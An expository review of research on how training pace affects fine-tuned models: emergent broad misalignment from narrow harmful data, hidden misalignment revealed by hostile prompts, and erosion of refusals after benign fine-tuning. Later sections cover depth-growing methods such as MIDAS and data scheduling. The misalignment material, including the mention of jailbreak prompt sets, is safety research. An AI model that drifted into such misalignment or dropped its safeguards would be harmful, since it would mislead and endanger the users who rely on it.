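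The penalty is better evidence than the correlation because it intervenes on the proposed cause. But that cause doesn't explain all the results. Lion remained well behind Muon, and the penalty made plain SGD worse, even though SGD's updates were the most concentrated. The team also spent little time varying each algorithm's settings, so the finding about learning rate is less secure than the one about algorithms.

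The two studies disagree about whether misalignment increases with model size. Schreiber and Goldstein report a correlation of 0.67 between size and misalignment across 13 models, while Jason reports roughly equal misalignment in all models above 1 billion weights. Pace may explain part of the disagreement. Schreiber and Goldstein chose each model's learning rate by rules of thumb for its size and gave all models the same number of steps, so larger models may have progressed further in those steps. The correlation also depends heavily on a few very large models.

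### Why the general solution may win at any pace

According to Zhang and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues (2026) measured efficiency and stability and found that the general solution is much easier to reach than the narrow one. An efficient solution lowers the loss a lot with a small change to the weights, and a stable one still works when the weights are disturbed.

Efficiency would favour the general solution at every learning rate. Suppose a weight a controls general harmfulness and a weight b controls harmfulness only in code. Both weights start at 0, and the output on the training task is 2a + b, with a target of 1. The gradient is always twice as large for a as for b, so gradient flow ends at a = 0.4 and b = 0.2. The general weight then supplies 0.8 of the output and the narrow weight 0.2, and slower training doesn't change these shares.

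Training speed could have some influence through stability. If the narrow solution has a sharper minimum, large or noisy steps would be more likely to push a model out of it. A low learning rate might let a model stay at the narrow solution, but wouldn't necessarily lead it there.

Misalignment appears after the model learns the task, which may seem odd if the general solution is easier. The hidden misalignment in Qwen3-235B suggests that the general tendency may grow from the start of training. A weak version may be enough to make the model write insecure code, while a stronger one is needed before it shows in ordinary answers.

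Arnold and Lörch (2025) split the change in a model's behaviour during such fine-tuning into components. According to Schreiber and Goldstein's summary, alignment made up only about 3% of the total change and deteriorated last, after changes in style and persona had peaked. Measures of overall change could therefore easily miss the deterioration in alignment. This order, like any order of learning, doesn't by itself imply that pace matters.

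Changing what the model is trained on has a clearer rationale than changing how fast it is trained. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* compares four ways to prevent broad misalignment while still allowing the narrow kind. One penalises departures from a safe model's outputs, which raises the training loss of the general solution. Mixing in ordinary training examples worked best overall, provided the researchers chose examples where aligned and misaligned models differed most in how well they predicted the text.

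Such restrictions may not hold if training continues. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) constrains selected internal features during fine-tuning to prevent misalignment. This worked well for one pass over the data, but misalignment eventually returned with more passes. For the longer runs, the researchers replaced a learning rate that fell linearly from 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ to zero with a constant 3.75 × 10⁻⁵. Both give the same accumulated learning rate over the first pass, so the longer runs differed mainly in their total amount of training rather than their speed over that pass.

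### Losing refusals on harmless data

Fine-tuning can also make a model less safe when the new data contain nothing harmful. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) studied how often fine-tuned models comply with harmful requests they previously refused. This loss of safety is mainly forgetting, so the learning rate may matter more here than in emergent misalignment.

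One study fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers. The model complied with 15.96% of harmful requests after training with the usual settings, but only 4.62% with the best combination of learning rate, batch size and related settings. Its score for following instructions also rose, from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10. Runs with gentler settings made more passes over the data to compensate for slower learning, so less training is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

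Kim and colleagues propose that safe behaviour occupies a narrower region of the weights than general ability does. To test this, they added random noise to the weights. At a standard deviation of 0.004, the model's refusals had disappeared, while its ability to follow instructions declined only slowly. Large steps or small batches could therefore push a model out of the safe region with little visible loss of usefulness.

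The improvement was smaller on other tests. On WildJailbreak, a collection of prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, the best settings reduced harmful responses from 57.50% to 48.85%. The model also did worse on harmless prompts from the same collection, scoring 74.76 instead of 80.48. The main measure counts any response containing phrases such as "I cannot" or "Hello!" as safe, so it is a rough guide to how the model would behave. The researchers also matched runs by instruction-following scores, not training loss.

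The choice of data mattered at least as much as the settings. Fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another ordinary data set, produced no harmful responses on the main test, even without special settings.

Kim and colleagues also recommend a moving average of the weights,

θ_avg ← βθ_avg + (1 − β)θ

which reduced harmful responses to 2.70% with β = 0.25. They credit the average with preserving knowledge from the original model. But with this formula, the original weights' share falls to 0.25¹⁰, about one millionth, after ten steps. If training instead continues from the averaged weights each time, the formula just makes every step 25% shorter. The result may be real, but the formula doesn't support their explanation.

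### What the designs can settle

Across the studies, more training on harmful data usually brings more misalignment. Researchers who accounted for training loss found little sign that the learning rate itself selects a narrow or general solution. The slow GPT-4o run may have stopped at an earlier stage, so it doesn't contradict this.

This seems to conflict with Rofin and colleagues, who found more forgetting at higher learning rates even at the same loss. Both results could hold if a low alignment score has two causes. A model may generalise from harmful examples, which would depend mainly on how far training has progressed, and it may forget its safety training, which would also depend on step size. Kim and colleagues' experiments concern forgetting. Zhang and colleagues' scores could reflect both causes, so a large effect of the harmful data might obscure a small effect of pace on forgetting.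 No one has yet separated the two causes.

A decisive experiment would fine-tune one susceptible open-weight model at five or more learning rates spanning at least a 30-fold range, with several seeds at each. Slow runs would continue until they reached the same loss as fast ones on new examples of the narrow task. Researchers would test checkpoints throughout training for broad misalignment, with and without hostile instructions. Matching runs on harmless data would show how much of the damage is due to forgetting.

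The slow runs should not get their extra steps only by repeating the data. At 0.03 times the learning rate, Schreiber and Goldstein's 43 steps would become about 1,430, or 33 passes over their examples, which would encourage memorisation. Reducing the batch size from 128 to 4 would fit about 1,350 steps into a single pass. It would also keep the ratio of learning rate to batch size nearly constant, so the comparison would mainly test step size. Further runs with more data and the original batch size could test the effect of lower noise.

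If misalignment plotted against loss follows the same curve at every training pace, pace only determines how far along that curve the model gets. If slow runs stay aligned at losses where fast runs are broadly misaligned, and hostile instructions don't reveal hidden misalignment in the slow runs, then pace has changed which solution the model learns.

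## Growing the model or changing the data during training

Fine-tuning changes the data but not the size of the network. Developers can also enlarge a network during training, which saves computation because the early steps run on a smaller model. The finished network may have the same architecture as one trained at full size throughout, but it can reach a different solution because each enlarged network starts from what the smaller one learned.

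### What a larger network inherits

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to its input. The simplest layer of this kind multiplies a number x by 1 + a. To output 4x, one layer needs a = 3. Two layers output (1 + a)(1 + b)x, so many pairs of weights give 4x. Gradient flow keeps (1 + a)² − (1 + b)² constant, so the final pair depends on when and how we add the second layer.

| Training | Final a | Final b |
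|---|---|---|
| Both layers from the start, a = b = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| New layer with b = 0, added when a = 1 | 1.40 | 0.66 |
| New layer with b = 0, added when a = 2 | 2.11 | 0.29 |
| New layer with b = 0, added when a = 3 | 3 | 0 |
| New layer copied from the first when a = 3 | 1 | 1 |

All five networks compute 4x, so their solutions differ only internally. A layer added after the first has solved the task has nothing left to learn. If the new layer is instead a copy of the first, the output rises to 16x and the loss jumps, but the two layers then contribute equally.

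Speed matters here even under gradient flow, because a slower run has a smaller value of a when it adds the layer. Speed also matters when the data changes after a fixed number of steps.

### How stacking works

Most methods for growing a language model in depth, known as stacking, follow the same steps:

1. Train a shallow network for a while.
2. Copy some of its layers and insert the copies.
3. Continue training all the layers, and repeat until the network is deep enough.

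The methods differ in which layers they copy. If a network has three blocks of layers, A, B and C, progressive stacking, which Gong and colleagues introduced in 2019, doubles it to ABCABC. Gradual stacking, which Reddi and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds one block per stage by copying the last one, giving ABCC. *On the Inductive Bias of Stacking Towards Improving Reasoning* (Saunshi, Miryoosefi and colleagues, 2024) proposed MIDAS, which copies the middle block, giving ABBC. The last layers of a transformer have a special role in producing the output, so a copy of them in the middle is a poor starting point.

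The pace of growth depends on how a total of T steps is divided among k stages. Saunshi and colleagues give stage i

Tᵢ = T · i^α / (1^α + 2^α + … + k^α)

steps. With six stages of 4, 8, … 24 layers and α = 1, the stages take 1/21, 2/21 and so on up to 6/21 of the steps. The average depth is then 17.3 layers instead of 24, which makes training about 1.39 times as fast. A larger α moves through the small sizes sooner.

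### The claim that stacking favours reasoning

Saunshi and colleagues compared MIDAS with ordinary training on the same data in the same order. The table shows the results for α = 2. A calculator did the arithmetic in the word problems.

| Weights | Training | Validation loss | Questions from memory | Questions about a given text | Maths word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Ordinary | 1.996 | 13.2 | 33.3 | 23.5 |
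| 1 billion | MIDAS | 2.009 | 11.7 | 36.3 | 29.0 |
| 2 billion | Ordinary | 1.926 | 15.2 | 39.1 | 27.1 |
| 2 billion | MIDAS | 1.929 | 15.7 | 40.2 | 38.2 |
| 8 billion | Ordinary | 1.841 | 21.1 | 39.6 | 34.9 |
| 8 billion | MIDAS | 1.844 | 21.8 | 40.0 | 43.1 |

The grown models had a slightly higher loss but did much better on word problems. Their advantage on questions about a given text was smaller and had almost disappeared at 8 billion weights. For the smallest size, the researchers also compared scores at equal validation loss throughout training. The grown model did better on word problems and questions about a text, but not on questions from memory. Differences in pretraining progress therefore can't explain the gap.

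They then tested simple skills that reasoning might depend on. The models had to continue a repeated sequence of nonsense words, look up the value of a variable, or do a small sum with variables. MIDAS did better on all of these except the hardest lookups, which required following two links between variables. On those, both models did no better than chance. After fine-tuning on only 64 examples, MIDAS led by more than 20 percentage points on lookups with one or two links.

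The choice of layers to copy evidently matters, because growth alone doesn't produce this advantage. Gradual stacking with the same schedule scored 17.3 on word problems, below ordinary training.

Saunshi and colleagues conjecture that MIDAS works because copied blocks stay similar for the rest of training. The network would then resemble a looped model, which applies the same layers several times and may suit problems solvable by repeating a step. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) notes that earlier work only hinted at how far grown and looped models share a bias towards reasoning.

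### Inside a grown model

In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) looked for internal differences between grown and ordinary models. They trained 32-layer models with 360 million weights and 24-layer models with 1.7 billion, using α = 1 and blocks of four layers. All grown models reached full depth before the learning rate began to fall. They tested MIDAS and their own variant, LIDAS, which copies the layers around the exact middle. In an eight-layer network, MIDAS copies layers 1–4 and LIDAS copies layers 3–6.

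In ordinary transformers, the later layers often contribute little. To measure this, Kapl and colleagues trained a small adapter for each layer that turns that layer's output into a prediction, as if the model stopped there. On a variable-lookup task, the larger ordinary model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. Skipping late layers also hurt the grown models more. The pattern was less clear at the smaller size and depended on the task.

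The researchers then swapped neighbouring groups of layers. Swapping single layers did little harm to any model, except near the input. As the groups got longer, the ordinary model's accuracy soon fell sharply, but the grown models tolerated swaps of up to four layers fairly well. Swapping groups of eight in the middle reduced the ordinary model to chance accuracy, while the grown models stayed above chance. But reversing the order of four consecutive layers hurt the grown models badly, especially across the boundary between two blocks. Whole blocks are therefore partly interchangeable, but the layers within them have a fixed order.

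Each layer adds to the residual stream, the running sum of the layers' outputs so far. In the ordinary model, the direction of attention's contribution relative to the stream changed little from layer to layer. In the middle of the grown models, the contributions followed a cycle, with attention adding least in the first layer of each block and most in the last. Layers in the same position within their blocks also had similar roles. For example, the third layer of each block drew directly on almost all earlier layers.

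Similar cycles appeared in larger models grown in blocks of three and smaller ones grown in blocks of eight, again with peaks at the ends of blocks. This is good evidence that how a model is grown has a lasting effect on it, because the architecture and data were the same and the pattern followed the block size.

The effect on behaviour is less certain. The table gives results for the larger models, including one that used LayerNorm-Scaling instead of growth. LayerNorm-Scaling is an architectural change intended to make later layers more useful. The last two columns show scores after further training on mathematical web pages.

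| Training | Validation loss | Maths word problems | Synthetic tests | Word problems after maths training | Synthetic tests after maths training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.96 | 13.8 | 34.8 | 23.3 | 42.8 |
| MIDAS | 1.97 | 16.1 | 40.9 | 24.0 | 55.5 |
| LIDAS | 1.96 | 18.6 | 47.3 | 24.6 | 53.0 |
| LayerNorm-Scaling | 1.97 | 11.0 | 44.4 | 17.8 | 50.6 |

At nearly equal loss, the grown models did better on both kinds of reasoning test, while their scores on questions answered from memory hardly changed. But extra mathematical training shrank LIDAS's lead on word problems from 4.8 points to 1.3. Before this training, LayerNorm-Scaling beat MIDAS on the synthetic tests, although by Kapl and colleagues' measures it used its later layers even less than the ordinary model did. Better scores on these tests therefore don't require growth or greater use of depth.

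The MIDAS results also vary with the random seed. At the smaller model size, MIDAS scored 28.2 on the synthetic tests with one seed and 34.1 with another, while ordinary training scored about 30 both times. The internal differences are better established than the gain in reasoning.

### Growth that ends near the same loss

Growth can be much more abrupt than this. In *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion*, Bu (2025) trained networks with zero or one transformer layer for 80% of the run, then expanded them to full depth in a single step. The final validation loss was within 0.5% of that from ordinary training for a 12-layer model with 124 million weights, and within 0.2% for a 60-layer model with 7 billion. This saved about 80% of the computation.

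A full-size model trained from scratch for only the last 20% of the steps ended with a clearly higher loss, so the small model's training helped.

These results don't contradict the claim about reasoning. Bu mainly compares losses, which shows that abrupt growth need not worsen the pretraining loss, but doesn't show whether the grown network works in the same way.

The loss immediately after a model is grown is a poor predictor of its final loss. In *Landscape-Aware Growing*, Karp, Saunshi and colleagues (2024) expanded a trained 12-layer BERT to 16 layers in 30 different ways, then trained each version for another 100,000 steps. The correlation between initial and final loss was −0.51, so versions with lower initial loss tended to finish with higher loss. The loss after 5,000 steps had a correlation of 0.98 with the final loss.

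This resembles the two-layer example, where adding a layer that does nothing preserves the function but leaves the new layer unused. Bu likewise found that setting new layers to zero preserves the loss but can stop them from learning. The loss may have to rise temporarily for the network to start using its new layers.

Growth can also worsen the fit if the old layers can't adapt. In *Growing Transformers*, Bochkov (2025) froze each block before adding the next and got a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 4.12, compared with 3.71 for joint training. Each figure comes from a single run.

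### Whether the pace of growth matters

The experiments with MIDAS mostly compare growing with not growing. Saunshi and colleagues also varied the pace for their smallest model.

| Schedule | Share of steps at full depth | Validation loss | Questions from memory | Maths word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 29% | 2.028 | 11.6 | 30.3 |
| α = 2 | 40% | 2.009 | 11.7 | 29.0 |
| α = 3 | 49% | 1.999 | 12.5 | 33.3 |
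| Ordinary | 100% | 1.996 | 13.2 | 23.5 |

More time at full depth lowered the loss and improved memory, but scores on the word problems showed no such trend. All three grown models beat ordinary training, and the one that spent the most time at full depth did best. Increasing the number of stages from six to eight lowered the word-problem score from 30.3 to 27.0 with α = 1 but raised it from 29.0 to 29.8 with α = 2. These differences are small enough that they may be due to chance. Growth seems to have influenced the solution, but its pace had no clear effect on reasoning.

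Bu varied when the model was expanded and in how many stages. Expanding in several stages gave no lower loss than expanding once. The best time to expand depended on the learning rate. With a warmup-stable-decay schedule, a small language model could still catch up with ordinary training when it was expanded about 80% of the way through, but with a cosine schedule it failed to catch up even when expanded at about 50%. While the learning rate was constant, catching up took about 30,000 steps whether expansion came early or late. Late expansion under a cosine schedule probably fails because the learning rate is by then too low for the new layers to finish learning, so the failure isn't evidence that the model learned a different solution.

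### When the model sees which data

Developers also change the data during a run, often saving the best material for the end. But if the learning rate falls at the same time, each of those examples changes the weights less. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (October 2026) analyses this trade-off in a simple model. Let η(t) be the learning rate and γ(t) the share of special data in the batch at time t. The total learning rate that the special data receive after time s is

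R(s) = ∫ₛᵀ η(t)γ(t) dt

For a feature that only the special data teach, the final loss is

½λθ₀² · e^(−2λR(0)) + ½hλν ∫₀ᵀ η(s)² · e^(−2λR(s)) ds

where θ₀ is the feature's initial error, λ its curvature, ν the variance of the gradient noise and h the time between steps. The first term is what training has not yet learned. The second is noise, which later special data can still remove.

Suppose a tenth of all the data is special. At a constant learning rate η, R(0) is 0.1ηT regardless of where the special data appear, so their position affects only the noise term. Putting them all at the end is best, because they then remove noise from the whole run. If the learning rate falls linearly from η to zero, R(0) is 0.005ηT when the special data fill the last tenth of the run and 0.05ηT when they are spread evenly. With this schedule, special examples teach the model more when they come earlier,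 although later noise may partly undo their effect.

The researchers tested this by continuing to train a model with 630 million weights on web text and mathematical pages. When the learning rate fell throughout, mixing the mathematics in earlier gave a lower final loss on mathematics than saving it for the end. When the rate was constant, saving it for the end gave the lower loss. The best results came from keeping the rate high when the mathematics was introduced and lowering it only near the end. This held in all 19 comparisons of when to start lowering the rate, including those with larger models.

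Other work also finds that the effect of data order depends on the learning-rate schedule. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes four runs, using two schedules, each with and without extra curated data in the last 10% of training. The curated data helped with warmup-stable-decay but slightly lowered the score with a cosine schedule. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) finds that ordering data helps most with schedules that lower the rate at the end. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) looks for the best position for data directly, by retesting the finished model on the data from each point in training to measure how well the model retained it.

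These results show that the learning rate affects how much a model learns from each part of its data. They are weaker evidence that it changes which solution the model learns. In the theoretical model, every feature has one correct value, so a schedule can only change how close training gets to that value and how much noise remains. The main experiments measure loss, not how the models work. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that models trained on differently ordered data go through the same sequence of phases, although small networks that learned tasks in opposite orders kept different representations.

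How quickly new data are introduced may affect a model's internal organisation more directly. The October 2026 study also trained mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to 8 of 64 small subnetworks, called experts, in each layer. Switching abruptly to data containing mathematics caused a spike in the measure of how unevenly the router used the experts. Introducing the mathematics gradually largely avoided the spike, even with the same learning rates. The experts that had handled the most mathematical text before the change tended to remain the busiest after a gradual change, while an abrupt change reshuffled the ranking. But the runs compared for these rankings also used different learning-rate schedules, so the pace of the data change may not be the only cause.

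### Scaling from one model to the next

Developers also scale by training a series of larger models, and they can do this quickly or slowly. The growth experiments provide no evidence about this pace, because they vary what happens within one run. A model that starts from new random weights inherits nothing directly from the one before. With the same architecture, data and training settings, its chance of reaching a given solution would be the same whether the previous model was six months or six years old.

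The pace of scaling could still matter indirectly. For example, training data may include text written by earlier models, and developers in a hurry may have less time to test new training methods. To measure such effects, researchers would have to vary those conditions while keeping the size of the final model fixed, because comparing small models with large ones only shows the effect of size.

Some large models start with weights from a smaller model. Karp and colleagues mention a model of about 100 billion weights that its developers grew from one with 16 billion. The solution such a model learns could depend on how far the smaller model had trained before it grew, but the number of months between the two models would make no direct difference.
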